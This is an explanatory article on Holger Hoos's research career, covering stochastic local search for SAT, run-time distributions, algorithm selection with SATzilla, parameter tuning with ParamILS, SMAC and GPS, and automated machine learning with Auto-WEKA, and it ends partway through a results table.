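# Holger Hoos: career and work from TU Darmstadt to UBC, Leiden and RWTH Aachen

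## Studies in Darmstadt and the doctorate on stochastic local search

Holger H. Hoos is a German-Canadian computer scientist who works on randomised search and on programs that choose and tune other algorithms. He earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Darmstadt with a thesis on algorithms that try to solve hard problems by guessing an answer and then repairing it. He later joined the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, moved to Leiden University in the Netherlands in 2016, and now holds an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship in artificial intelligence at RWTH Aachen University.

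### SAT and two ways of searching

Solving a combinatorial problem means arranging separate parts to meet certain conditions, such as making a timetable without clashes or planning a short round trip through a list of cities. A proposed timetable is quick to check, but finding one can take very long because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size). A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for all of NP. When Hoos wrote his thesis, the best known algorithms for such problems took exponential time in the worst case.

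SAT, or propositional satisfiability, was the first problem in NP that anyone proved to be NP-hard. It asks whether true/false values exist that make a given logical formula true. The formula usually comes as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Here is one with four variables:

- a or b
- not-a or c
- not-a or not-c
- not-b or d
- not-c or not-d

A systematic solver works through the possibilities without missing any. If a is true, the second clause requires c to be true and the third requires it to be false, so a cannot be true. If a is false, the first clause makes b true, the fourth makes d true, the fifth makes c false, and every clause is satisfied. If that branch had also failed, the solver would have proved that the formula has no solution.

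Local search starts from a complete guess, usually a random one, and changes one value at a time. A simple version picks a clause that fails and flips one of the variables in it:

| Flips so far | a | b | c | d | Failing clause | Next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | true | false | not-a or not-c | a |
| 1 | false | false | true | false | a or b | b |
| 2 | false | true | true | false | not-b or d | d |
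| 3 | false | true | true | true | not-c or not-d | c |
| 4 | false | true | false | true | none | |

Exactly one clause is unsatisfied at every stage before the last, so the number of unsatisfied clauses can't be used to measure progress. From the second flip on, the algorithm could just as well have undone its previous move. Stochastic local search makes such choices partly at random. It may visit the same assignment twice, and it can never prove that a formula has no solution.

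In *Stochastic Local Search*, Hoos (1998) gave two reasons for accepting this limitation. People often already know that a solution exists and only want to find it. Many applications also have deadlines, and a systematic solver that runs out of time loses its guarantee anyway. In 1992, Bart Selman, Hector Levesque and David Mitchell, and independently Jun Gu, had shown that local search could beat the best systematic SAT solvers on several classes of hard formulae. The example above has 16 possible assignments, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30.

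### The Darmstadt years

Hoos studied computing science, mathematics and molecular biology at Darmstadt, as he recounts in *General Information on Holger* (Hoos, 2004). He finished his Diplom, the German equivalent of a master's degree, in 1996 and became an academic assistant in Wolfgang Bibel's Intellectics group. Bibel was the founding president of what became the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, and "Intellectics" was his own word for AI together with parts of cognitive science.

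The Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, Germany's national scholarship foundation, supported Hoos for most of this time. His own list of awards includes a student scholarship for 1991–1996, a scholarship for study abroad in 1996–1997 and a postgraduate scholarship in 1998. The foundation funded a year's research visit to UBC's Laboratory for Computational Intelligence, where he did a significant part of his thesis work. He returned to UBC as a postdoctoral fellow after his doctorate.

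While working on his thesis, Hoos also founded and led SALIERI, a computer music project in Hermann Walter's automata theory group. Jürgen Kilian and Kai Renz worked on it with him in Darmstadt, and he also collaborated with Keith Hamel of UBC. Hoos described the project as not directly related to the thesis, but one of the thesis's test problems for SAT algorithms, the all-interval series, comes from serial composition. The problem is to order the twelve notes of the scale so that each appears once and the steps between neighbours cover every interval from one semitone to eleven. Such series go back to Alban Berg, and Ernst Krenek used them extensively. As far as Hoos knew, nobody had tested local search on them before.

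The Humboldt Foundation's profile of Hoos, *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for Artificial Intelligence 2022*, dates his doctorate to 1996, the year of his Diplom, but the title page of his thesis gives 30 September 1998 for the submission and 11 November 1998 for the defence. Bibel supervised the thesis and Walter was second examiner. The external examiner was Selman, by then at Cornell University, who had helped design most of the algorithms in which Hoos identified a flaw. Hoos wrote the thesis in English partly so that Selman could review it.

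### Run-time distributions

A randomised algorithm takes a different time on each run, even on the same formula. In the 1990s most researchers reported the average over many runs, sometimes with a standard deviation. Hoos argued that they should report the whole run-time distribution, which gives the probability that the algorithm has solved a given problem instance by each time t. To measure it, he ran the algorithm between 200 and 1,000 times on one instance, recorded each run time, and plotted the fraction of runs that had succeeded by each t. A stable average takes about as many runs, so measuring the distribution requires no extra computation.

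An example in the thesis shows how much information is lost in an average. The mean and standard deviation of an algorithm's run time are both 100 seconds, and someone wants to know how long to run it for a 99% chance of success. From the mean alone, the best general bound is 10,000 seconds, by Markov's inequality. Adding the standard deviation lowers the bound to 1,100 seconds, by Chebyshev's inequality. If the distribution is known to be exponential, the answer is 460 seconds.

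Averages can also produce a wrong ranking. Hoos compared two algorithms on one instance. One was quick at first but then got stuck, and solved the instance in only about 9% of runs however long it ran. The other was slower but eventually solved it. Their curves cross at about 120 steps, so an experimenter who stops every run at one fixed time will rank them differently depending on the time chosen. The full curves also show that the quick algorithm outperforms the slow one by about 24% if it is restarted about every 57 steps.

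He also objected to averaging over many different formulae. Even if restarting has no effect on any single formula, the curve averaged over easy and hard formulae will show an apparently ideal restart time, because frequent restarts favour the easy formulae at the expense of the hard ones. On a set of 100 random formulae, he found such an illusory optimum at roughly 750 steps. The criticism applied to much of the published work on local search for SAT.

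### Search methods built from parts

The better SAT algorithms of the time combined simple search strategies. GSAT, which Selman and his colleagues introduced in 1992, greedily flips whichever variable leaves the fewest clauses unsatisfied. GWSAT usually does the same, but with a fixed probability it takes a random-walk step, flipping a random variable in a randomly chosen unsatisfied clause. Hoos proposed the generalised local search machine as a common notation for such combinations. Each state represents one simple strategy, and the transitions determine when the algorithm switches strategies. GWSAT needs three states, one for drawing a random starting assignment, one for greedy flips and one for random-walk steps.

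The model separates search from control, so a designer can add a new strategy to an old algorithm by adding a state. Hoos also sketched machines that learn their own transition probabilities and groups of machines that exchange promising assignments. He had built hardly any of these, and he admitted that the SAT algorithms in the thesis used very little of what the model could express.

### Which algorithms can get stuck for ever

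Hoos proved that GWSAT is approximately complete whenever wp, the probability of a random-walk step, is above zero. This means that on every formula that has a solution, the probability that the algorithm has found one approaches 1 as the run time grows.

The proof rests on an observation that can be checked in the table above. Any clause that fails under the current assignment must contain at least one variable whose value differs in the nearest solution, since otherwise that solution would violate the clause too. A random-walk step therefore always has some chance of moving closer to the solution. For a formula with n variables and k clauses of at most l variables each, that chance is at least wp/(k·l) per step, so the chance of walking straight to a solution from any assignment is at least (wp/(k·l))^n. This bound does not depend on earlier steps, so the algorithm repeatedly gets the same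 minimum chance, and the probability of never finding a solution is zero.

This guarantee has little practical value, since the bound is about 10^−341 for 100 variables, 430 three-variable clauses and wp = 0.5. The negative results matter more because they concern three refinements of WalkSAT that were among the strongest SAT algorithms available at the time. WalkSAT always picks a failing clause first and then decides which of its variables to flip. WalkSAT with tabu refuses to flip a variable that it flipped recently. Novelty ranks the variables in the clause by how many clauses would fail after the flip, and takes the best or the second best, depending partly on which it flipped last. R-Novelty also considers how far apart the top two are.

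Hoos gave a six-clause formula on which Novelty can run forever without finding the solution. Three of the clauses together force x1 and x2 to be true. The fourth rules out x1, x2 and y all being true, and the last two require y to be true if either z1 or z2 is. The only solution has x1 and x2 true and the rest false. If Novelty starts with all five variables true, only the fourth clause fails. Reaching the solution requires flipping y, but that repairs one clause and breaks two, while flipping x1 or x2 repairs one and breaks one. Novelty therefore ranks y third, and it never flips the third-ranked variable. No other clause that fails during the run contains y, so the algorithm keeps moving among the four combinations of x1 and x2. The same formula traps the other two algorithms. R-Novelty had a safeguard, a random flip every hundredth step, but a run can follow a pattern in which the fourth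 clause never fails at those steps.

For plain WalkSAT Hoos found no proof either way, and suspected that it was approximately complete.

Hoos fixed this by adding a random-walk state, as in GWSAT, and called the resulting algorithms Novelty+ and R-Novelty+. On 1,000 random formulae with 100 variables, Novelty needed 28,258 steps on average and Novelty+ needed 1,570. The medians were almost the same, 852 and 802, so nearly all of the gain came from the few formulae on which Novelty stalled. On an all-interval series of length ten, R-Novelty succeeded in 1.2% of runs of up to 100 million steps, while R-Novelty+ succeeded in every run, after 2.4 million steps on average. Restarting at fixed intervals would also remove the trap, but a badly chosen interval makes the search extremely slow, and nobody knows a good one in advance. A later version, Adaptive Novelty+, won the category for random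 formulae at the 2004 SAT competition.

Local search was not the best method for every problem. Hoos reported that on the all-interval series, good systematic solvers still beat every local search algorithm he knew of by a wide margin. The ranking among local search algorithms also varied by type of problem, and he suggested running several different solvers in parallel.

### Exponential run times

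The most surprising result came from the measurements. On hard instances, and with well-chosen settings, the run times of all these algorithms follow an approximately exponential distribution:

P(solved by time t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the mean run time. (Hoos wrote the curve with powers of 2, which makes his m the median.) Take m = 100 seconds. A single run then succeeds within 50 seconds with probability 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, and within 100 seconds with probability 63%.

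If the search has run for 50 seconds without success, this formula still gives it a 39% chance of succeeding in the next 50 seconds, the same as a fresh start. Two separate runs of 50 seconds both fail with probability 0.607 × 0.607 = 0.368, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, the same as for one run of 100 seconds. Restarting does not improve the odds because the chance of success in the next 50 seconds does not depend on how long the search has already run.

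This means that running independent copies in parallel speeds up the search in proportion to the number of processors. If ten copies run on ten processors, each with its own random choices, the probability that all ten are still searching at time t is (e^(−t/100))^10 = e^(−t/10). The first success therefore arrives after 10 seconds on average, ten times as fast as with one processor, and the processors don't need to communicate. From his measured distributions for a large block-stacking problem, Hoos calculated that the Novelty algorithm would keep this proportional speed-up to about 100 processors.

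The model's fit depends heavily on how hard the instance is. Hoos fitted an exponential curve to each instance separately and applied a standard statistical test of fit. For WalkSAT on the 1,000 random formulae with 100 variables, only 16.6% passed at the 1% level. Among the hardest quarter, 57.6% passed, and the fit kept improving with difficulty.

The exponential curve overestimates the chance of success mostly at the start of the run. A random assignment leaves many clauses unsatisfied, and the algorithm needs some steps to reduce their number before it has a real chance of success. On easy instances this initial search phase takes up a large part of the run, so a restart does harm because the algorithm has to repeat it. Running parallel copies has the same drawback. On a smaller block-stacking problem, the predicted efficiency dropped almost as soon as Hoos added processors. He then devised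 a modified curve with two more parameters to describe the initial phase, and for R-Novelty the share of formulae passing the test rose from 12.9% to 85.0%. Extra parameters always help a fit, but the new curve also removed the link between easy formulae and bad fits, which suggests that he had found the right cause.

The model also depends on the noise setting, which controls how often the algorithm makes a move other than the greedy one. With too much noise, the distribution stays exponential but the search gets slower. WalkSAT's median on the smaller block-stacking problem rose from about 13,500 steps at a setting of 0.5 to about 72,600 at 0.8. Too little noise is worse because some runs finish early while others get stuck for a very long time, which gives the distribution a long tail and makes restarts useful again.

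Blind guessing, which tests one random assignment after another, also has exponentially distributed run times. Hoos therefore proposed treating a good local search algorithm as blind guessing in a much smaller "virtual" search space, whose size one can calculate from the measured run times. He looked for a structural feature of the real search space that would correspond to this virtual space but found none.

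### The prize and the textbook

The German Informatics Society gave the thesis its dissertation prize for 1999, and it was published as a book the same year (Hoos (1999), *Stochastic Local Search*). In September 2004, Hoos and Thomas Stützle, a former colleague in Darmstadt, published the textbook *Stochastic Local Search: Foundations and Applications* (Hoos and Stützle (2004)). The two had also written the 1998 conference paper that first presented part of the run-time method. The textbook's opening part has chapters on generalised local search machines, the empirical analysis of algorithms and the structure of search spaces, each of which had been a chapter of the thesis.

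## University of British Columbia: programs that choose and tune algorithms

Hoos was a postdoctoral fellow at UBC from 1998 to 2000, an assistant professor from 2000 to 2005, an associate professor from 2005 to 2010 and a full professor from 2010, according to UBC Computer Science's profile, *Holger H. Hoos*. Some other profiles wrongly list him as a full professor from 2000. He was a founding member of the department's Bioinformatics, Theoretical and Empirical Algorithms (BETA) laboratory. UBC's Peter Wall Institute for Advanced Studies gave him an early-career award for 2001–2002 and made him a Distinguished Scholar in Residence from April 2010 to March 2011.

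He published on protein folding, RNA, auctions and music notation in these years, but his best-known UBC work is on programs that choose and tune other algorithms. His main partners were Kevin Leyton-Brown, a colleague in the department, and Frank Hutter, a Darmstadt graduate whose doctorate Hoos and Leyton-Brown helped to supervise. Hoos had already shown in his own thesis how much depends on the choice of algorithm and its settings.

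### Choosing a solver for each formula

Algorithm selection means predicting, for each problem instance, which of several algorithms will do best, and running that one. Suppose that two solvers have these run times on two formulae:

| | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 2 s | 900 s | 451 s |
| Solver B | 700 s | 4 s | 352 s |
| Perfect selector | 2 s | 4 s | 3 s |

Someone who wants a single solver will pick B for its better average and discard A, even though A is 350 times as fast on the first formula. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) argued in *SATzilla*, an article first published in 2008, that choosing solvers this way had led people to neglect many useful algorithms.

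A perfect selector is impossible in practice, because nobody can know a solver's exact run time without running it. SATzilla estimates run times from past runs. Its designers took 4,811 formulae, mostly from earlier SAT competitions, and ran seven solvers on each for up to 1,200 seconds. They also computed 48 features of each formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables and the progress a local search makes in one second. They then fitted a regression for each solver to predict the logarithm of its run time from these features. A run that hits the time limit shows only that the true time is longer, so they replaced such times with the model's own estimates, refitted the model, and repeated this until the estimates settled.

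Given a new formula, SATzilla works as follows:

1. It runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, in case the formula is easy. On the random formulae, the first of them solved 48% within five seconds.
2. It computes the features, which usually takes at least three seconds. If this takes more than 60 seconds, it switches to a fixed backup solver.
3. It predicts every solver's run time and runs the solver with the lowest prediction. If that solver crashes, it tries the next best.

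The predictions don't have to be accurate as long as they put the solvers in the right order. Predicting 50 seconds for A and 200 for B on the first formula above would be far off, but it would still lead to the right choice. Choosing the slower solver also wastes little time when the two are about equally fast.

SATzilla took 159 seconds on average on a mixture of random, handmade and industrial formulae, compared with 389 seconds for the best single solver. The gain was smaller on industrial formulae alone, about 23%. Some of these were so large that computing the features was slow, and SATzilla had to use the backup solver on 15.5% of the test formulae.

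More than 30 solvers entered the 2007 SAT Competition, where SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in nine categories. It won no medals for satisfiable random formulae, a category that local search solvers dominated. The team had left local search solvers out of SATzilla's main set because they can never finish on a formula that has no solution. The team later trained SATzilla's models to predict a solver's competition score, which is always zero for local search on an unsatisfiable formula. The predictions therefore accounted for this weakness, and the team could add local search solvers to the set.

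Hoos lists three first prizes and two second prizes for SATzilla at the 2009 competition, which again had nine categories. At the 2012 SAT Challenge, SATzilla came first in two of the three main tracks, second in the other, and first in a track for portfolios that run solvers in sequence, according to UBC Computer Science's *SATzilla Challenge* (2012). A portfolio is a program that draws on several solvers, and the organisers gave separate awards to portfolios and single solvers. SAT Challenge 2012's *Results* (2012) lists SATzilla as the best portfolio in the applications track and glucose, by Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon, as the best single solver.

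Mladen Nikolić of the University of Belgrade considered SATzilla the most successful portfolio for SAT but found it hard to understand, reimplement or modify. In *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011), Nikolić proposed a simpler selector that looks up the most similar formulae in the training set.

### Tuning one solver for a class of problems

SATzilla takes its solvers as they are. Algorithm configuration means automatically searching for the parameter settings that make an algorithm perform best on a class of problems. If θ stands for one complete choice of settings and c(θ) for the resulting cost, usually the mean run time, the task is to find

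θ* = argmin c(θ)

No formula for c exists, so the only way to estimate it is to run the algorithm. Hutter, Hoos and Thomas Stützle introduced a method called ParamILS in 2007, and Hutter, Hoos and colleagues (2014), in *ParamILS*, gave a fuller account of it, first published in 2009. It automates what many developers do by hand:

1. It compares the default settings with ten random ones and starts from the best.
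2. It changes one parameter at a time and keeps any change that improves the result or leaves it equally good.
3. When no single change helps, it makes three random changes and repeats step 2.
4. It continues from the new settings if they are at least as good as those it had before step 3. Otherwise it goes back to the old ones. After each round there is also a 1% chance that it starts again from random settings.

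This is stochastic local search again, with a solver's settings in place of the true/false values.

It is hard to decide how many instances to use for each comparison. If ParamILS uses too few, it finds settings that work only on those instances, but using too many leaves time to test very few settings. FocusedILS, a version of ParamILS, compares two combinations of settings on the same instances and with the same random seeds. It adds runs until one combination has at least as many runs as the other and does at least as well on the runs they share. Good combinations then receive extra runs, so their performance estimates are the most reliable. The article proves that the probability of FocusedILS finding the best settings approaches 1 as the search continues, though with a finite set of training instances, these are only the best settings for that set.

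ParamILS also stops hopeless runs early. If one choice of settings solves 100 instances in a total of 10 seconds, and another is still working on its first instance after 10 seconds, the second must have the worse average and doesn't need to finish.

### The SPEAR experiment

Domagoj Babić, then at UBC, wrote the SAT solver SPEAR to support Calysto, a program that looks for bugs in software. He spent a week optimising it by hand, including about 20 of its search parameters. In *Boosting Verification by Automatic Tuning of Decision Procedures* (2007), Hutter, Babić and colleagues tested whether ParamILS could do better. By then SPEAR had 26 parameters, which allowed about 8 × 10^17 configurations.

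They used 754 formulae from hardware verification at IBM and 604 from Calysto, with half of each set for tuning and half for testing. Ten copies of FocusedILS ran in parallel for two days on the hardware formulae and three days on the software formulae. These are the mean run times on the test formulae that the hand-tuned version could solve:

| Formulae | Tuned by hand | Tuned by ParamILS | Speed-up |
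|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 341 s | 75 s | 4.5 times |
| Software | 787 s | 1.35 s | over 500 times |

The hand-tuned version also failed on four software formulae, while the new one solved all of them in under 20 seconds each.

The 500-fold speedup was partly due to SPEAR's poor performance at the start. Babić had tuned it on a few small and medium-sized formulae, and it did badly on the hard ones from Calysto. MiniSAT, a leading solver of the time and the strongest competing solver in the experiment, averaged 161 seconds on the software test set, about 100 times as long as the tuned SPEAR.

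The best settings differed between the two uses. SPEAR did better on software formulae when it restarted after only 50 dead ends and made no random decisions, while on hardware formulae it did better with about 5% of decisions made at random. Babić had considered removing a mechanism that eliminates clauses and variables because it had not helped consistently, but it became useful once ParamILS found good settings for it. An automatically tuned SPEAR won a category of the 2007 competition for satisfiability modulo theories, an extension of SAT that can handle arithmetic.

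### Predicting which settings to try

In 2011, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown introduced SMAC (sequential model-based algorithm configuration) in *Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration*. Unlike ParamILS, SMAC builds a model of how settings affect run time, which it uses to estimate how well untried settings will work.

SMAC first fits ten regression trees to random samples of the runs so far. Each tree predicts the run time from the settings and the features of the instance. SMAC's forecast is the mean of these predictions, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

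SMAC then looks for settings with a high expected improvement:

EI(θ) = E[max(b − t(θ), 0)]

where b is the average run time of the best settings so far and t(θ) is the unknown average for the new ones. Suppose that b is 10 seconds. If the model is certain that some settings will take 9.5 seconds, their expected improvement is 0.5. If other settings are equally likely to take 4 or 18 seconds, their expected improvement is half of 6, or 3. SMAC prefers these uncertain settings even though their predicted average is 11 seconds, because it can discard them if they turn out badly. Every second candidate is random, which protects the search against a misleading model.

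Finally, SMAC compares the candidate with the best settings so far, on instances already used to test those settings. It starts with one run, then adds two, then four, and drops the candidate as soon as its average is worse. If the candidate is still at least as good after the same number of runs, it becomes the new best.

SMAC did well in 17 tests in which each solver run lasted at most five seconds. Six of these tests used whole sets of instances, and in all six SMAC was the best method or statistically tied with the best. One test used CPLEX, a commercial program with 76 search parameters that solves planning and scheduling problems. CPLEX took 4.87 seconds on average with its default settings, 2.71 with settings from FocusedILS and 1.20 with settings from SMAC.

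SMAC was less suited to long runs because it did not yet stop hopeless ones early. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per run, one search made only 49 runs in two days of computing time, and 15 of them hit the limit. On that task, SMAC's results were three times worse than ParamILS's.

### Programming by optimisation

When Babić saw how much better SPEAR's automatic settings were, he turned more of its fixed choices into parameters, brought back alternatives he had abandoned and wrote new ones. This led Hoos to propose, in *Programming By Optimization* (2012), that developers should work this way from the start. In programming by optimisation (PbO), they leave design choices open and let an optimiser settle them for each use.

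Hoos argued that programmers usually choose between alternatives by intuition, experience and a few quick experiments. But the choices interact in unexpected ways, and the best combination depends on each user's inputs. A programmer who deletes the losing alternative early may therefore delete the one that would have worked best for another user. The proposal covers only choices that affect a program's performance but not the correctness of its results.

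The project's web page, UBC Computer Science's *Programming by Optimisation (PbO)*, groups the ways of adopting the idea into five levels:

| Level | What developers do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tune the parameters that a program already has |
| 1 | Also turn fixed values and abandoned code in it into parameters |
| 2 | Keep the alternatives that come up during normal development |
| 3 | Look for alternatives in many parts that affect performance |
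| 4 | Look for them in every part that might benefit, and fix no choice without a convincing reason |

In tutorial slides also called *Programming by Optimization*, Hoos and Hutter (2014) reported speed-ups of 2 to 52 times for CPLEX at level 0, 3 to 118 times for the planning program LPG at level 1, and 4.5 to 500 times for SPEAR at levels 2 to 3. The programs differ, and so does the quality of their defaults, so the figures can't show how much the higher levels add.

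Hoos also wrote a first version of a tool for C programs. Developers mark alternative blocks of code, and the tool produces an ordinary C program with one parameter for each choice. A configurator such as ParamILS can then set the parameters.

Hoos answered the objection that searching such large spaces takes too much computing by saying that the search had often given good results with a modest amount of computing, that it can run on many processors at once, and that its results improve the longer it runs. Tuning SPEAR for software verification took about 30 processor-days. That is a lot of computing for one user, but it costs much less than months of a programmer's time.

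Writing alternatives also takes work, and every combination could contain bugs. Hoos expected developers to concentrate on the few components that most affect speed, and to test each alternative separately. Ten choices with three options each give 59,049 possible programs but only 30 pieces of code to test. He accepted that some errors might appear only in certain combinations, and relied on good programming practice to prevent most of them.

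Over-tuning is a harder problem, in which an optimiser may find settings that suit the training instances but fail elsewhere. Hoos's answer was to borrow precautions from machine learning, such as choosing representative training inputs and testing on separate ones, and to run the optimiser again when the inputs change. The SPEAR results partly support this approach, since the speed-ups held on formulae that ParamILS had not used for tuning. But those formulae came from the same two collections as the training set, so the results don't show how well the settings work on other types of problem. In another test, settings tuned on a mixture of mostly competition formulae made SPEAR 78 times as fast on the software set, although the mixture included 30 formulae from Calysto.

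### Auto-WEKA and automated machine learning

Machine learning presents the same two problems. A user has to choose a learning algorithm and also its hyperparameters, the settings that control how it learns. AutoML (automated machine learning) means automating these choices and the preparation of the data. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, which appeared at the data-mining conference KDD in 2013, treated the choice of algorithm and settings as a single problem:

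(A*, λ*) = argmin over A and λ of (1/k) · Σᵢ L(A, λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ)

Here A is a learning algorithm and λ its settings. The user's data is split k times into a training part Tᵢ and a validation part Vᵢ. L is the share of Vᵢ that the algorithm gets wrong after learning from Tᵢ, and the aim is the lowest average error over the k splits. The choice of algorithm becomes one more parameter, and an algorithm's settings matter only when it is selected. A configurator such as SMAC can then search algorithms and settings together.

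The team applied this to WEKA, a free collection of machine-learning software. Auto-WEKA could choose among 39 classification methods and several ways of discarding uninformative parts of the data, with 786 parameters in all. The choice of method alone mattered a great deal. With default settings, the error rates of WEKA's methods on Dorothea, one of the test datasets, ranged from 4.93% to 99.24%.

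The experiments used 21 datasets, including 15 from a public repository, three image-recognition tasks from earlier research and two versions of the CIFAR-10 image collection. One baseline tried all 39 methods with their default settings and kept the one with the lowest validation error. A stronger baseline also tried random combinations of settings, using an average of 400 processor-hours per dataset. Auto-WEKA had 120 processor-hours. The team tested one version with SMAC and another with a rival optimiser, TPE.

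Auto-WEKA had a lower validation error than both baselines on 20 of the 21 datasets. On fresh test data it won on 15, tied on three and lost on three. The smaller lead suggests some of its gains came from fitting the validation data too closely, although it won on all 11 of the largest datasets, where that risk is lower. On the smaller version of CIFAR-10 it reduced the error from 64.5% to 55.9%, but on a set of Amazon reviews its error was 37.6%, compared with 28.4% for the baselines.

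The count of 15 wins also uses the result of whichever Auto-WEKA version did better on each test set, which a user could not know in advance. The SMAC version alone had 12 wins, three ties and six losses against the better of the two baselines, based on the published error rates.

The SATzilla article won the IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize in 2010, and Auto-WEKA won KDD's test-of-time award in 2023. A later article by Hutter, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown on predicting run times won the 2021 Prominent Paper Award of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

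AutoML has had its own conference since 2022. Some of its leading methods do not search as Auto-WEKA did. Hutter's TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial datasets. It uses the labelled rows of a new table to predict the missing labels, without first comparing dozens of methods and settings. In October 2026 Hutter won a German AI innovation award for TabPFN and his research on AutoML.

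## Leiden and Aachen: two chairs and the Humboldt Professorship

News that Hoos would leave Vancouver for Leiden came out on 24 November 2016. Leiden became his main affiliation in January 2017, according to *Holger's Home Page*, the UBC site he had kept since 2004. He became Professor of Machine Learning at the Leiden Institute of Advanced Computer Science (LIACS) and stayed on at UBC as an adjunct professor. In 2017 he also founded the Automated Design of Algorithms (ADA) research group, as Universiteit Leiden's *Holger Hoos* records.

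Hoos gave his inaugural lecture at Leiden on 27 October 2017, exactly 97 years after Albert Einstein, once a guest professor there, gave his, as Hoos (2018) noted in *Beyond Programming*. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Artificial intelligence to extend, not replace human capabilities*, Hoos expected machines with full human-level intelligence to soon surpass people at everything, though nobody could say when. He had come to think that such machines were "not all that desirable". He argued that evolution prepared people for local events and short-term dealings, and that it works too slowly to adapt them to the long-term, global effects of their actions. He thought AI should make up for that weakness, for example by helping people manage limited resources.

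This argument is about which abilities AI should supply. Whether a program extends or replaces someone's work also depends on how people use it. For example, ParamILS replaced Babić's hand-tuning of SPEAR, but it also led him to write more alternatives.

Hoos also said in the lecture that computer science, which grew out of mathematics and engineering, now had a third foundation in empirical science. Hardware and software had become about as complex as living organisms, he said, so researchers needed controlled experiments and statistics to understand them. His best-known configuration tools were soon tested in such an experiment.

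### How performance changes with the settings

ParamILS and SMAC rely on little more than the assumption that similar settings perform similarly. Such tools use search methods developed for hard combinatorial problems, where a search can get stuck at many solutions that are only locally good. Yasha Pushak, a doctoral student at UBC, and Hoos knew of no study that had checked whether tuning a solver is that hard.

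They suspected that it was not. A parameter that controls how greedy a local search is, like WalkSAT's noise setting in Hoos's thesis, should have one best value between two bad extremes. The run time should then be a unimodal function of the parameter, falling to a single lowest point and then rising. It might even be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below the curve.

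Measuring every combination of settings was out of the question. EAX, a program that looks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, has only two parameters, and a complete map of them would have taken over 500 years of processor time. Pushak and Hoos, in *Algorithm Configuration Landscapes* (2018), therefore measured one parameter at a time:

1. They ran SMAC 25 times on each combination of solver and instance set, and kept the settings that did best on the training instances.
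2. They varied one numerical parameter and left all the others at these settings. They tried up to 15 values, most of them close to the best known one.
3. They ran the solver ten times on each instance for each value, took the median, and averaged over the instances. A run that hit the time limit counted as ten times the limit.
4. They resampled the results 1,001 times to get a 95% confidence interval for each value. If no unimodal curve could pass through all the intervals, they rejected unimodality, and they tested convexity in the same way.

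If four values of a parameter give run times of 10, 11.5, 9 and 12 seconds, the measurements have two dips. With intervals of 8–12, 9–14, 7–11 and 10–15 seconds, a curve through 10, 10, 10 and 12 fits them all, so the test rejects neither shape. If each interval extends only 0.2 seconds above and below the measurement, every possible curve must rise, fall and rise again, so the test rejects both shapes.

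The experiment covered ten combinations of solver and instance set, using six solvers for SAT, round-trip problems and mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers). It took 43.5 years of processor time, including the tuning. Of 193 parameter curves, the test rejected unimodality and convexity for only one. That parameter sets how many "backbone trials" the round-trip solver LKH makes. The rejection was due to the value 0, which probably switches off a poorly performing part of the algorithm.

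The figure of 192 out of 193 overstates the evidence, because a parameter that hardly affects the run time gives a flat curve and passes automatically. Only 18 of the curves were clearly not flat, and 17 of these passed. Some passed because their intervals were wide. The curve for one parameter of the SAT solver CaDiCaL visibly levels off at bad values, which a convex curve can't do, yet the test did not reject convexity. Pushak and Hoos attribute the levelling off to how they counted timed-out runs.

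The curves were also less regular on single instances. On average, a parameter's curve was convex on 92.6% of instances, but for the 18 sensitive parameters the figure was 66.1%. Hoos had warned in his thesis that averaging over formulae can hide what happens on each one. Here the average matters more, because a configurator looks for settings that work well across a whole set of instances.

One-parameter curves can't rule out a landscape with many valleys, because parameters may interact. In *AutoML Loss Landscapes*, Pushak and Hoos (2022) therefore tested whole grids of hyperparameter settings for machine learning. The full landscapes were unimodal or very close to it, though none was convex. A deliberately naive procedure, which tuned each hyperparameter once and in random order, found settings statistically tied with the best on every landscape. Pushak and Hoos still advised against models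 that ignore interactions altogether. The project's web page, University of British Columbia's *Algorithm Configuration Landscapes*, suggests that a few strong interactions are the reason.

Other tuning problems are much harder. Doerr, Dreo and Kerschke (2019) pointed to known examples in which a small change in one parameter makes an exponential difference to performance, and called for more study of when each case arises.

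### Golden parameter search

Golden section search, a method from 1953, takes advantage of a curve with a single valley. It tests two points inside a range, placed according to the golden ratio. For a range from 0 to 100, these are 38.2 and 61.8. If 38.2 gives the shorter run time, the lowest point can't lie above 61.8, so the method drops that part. The remaining range needs test points at 23.6 and 38.2, and 38.2 has already been tested. Each step therefore needs one new test and shrinks the range to 61.8% of its width. Ten steps reduce it from 100 to 0.8.

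In *Golden Parameter Search*, Pushak and Hoos (2020) presented GPS, a configurator that runs such a search for every numerical parameter in parallel. Run times are noisy, so GPS discards a value only after a statistical test shows that it is worse. It can also widen a range again if the best value seems to lie outside it.

Interactions are harder to deal with. Each search keeps the other parameters at their best known values, so its old measurements become less reliable whenever one of those values changes. GPS gives an old run the weight

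w = 0.2^Δ

where Δ is the distance between the settings at the time of the run and the current ones. A numerical change counts as a fraction of the parameter's range, and a change in a choice between named options counts as 1. If one number has moved by half its range, Δ is 0.5 and the run keeps 45% of its weight. If four of the named options have changed, Δ is the square root of 4, or 2, and the weight drops to 4%. GPS repeats runs whose weight has fallen to 5% or less.

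Pushak and Hoos compared GPS with SMAC and two other configurators, irace and GGA++, on six tuning tasks. The table gives the median speed-up over the default settings after 24 hours. Each method had three parallel runs on eight processor cores each, except SMAC, which uses one core per run and so got 24 runs. All methods had four times as many cores for the last task. A figure below 1 means tuning made the solver slower.

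| Solver and instances | GPS | SMAC | irace | GGA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH, round trips | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
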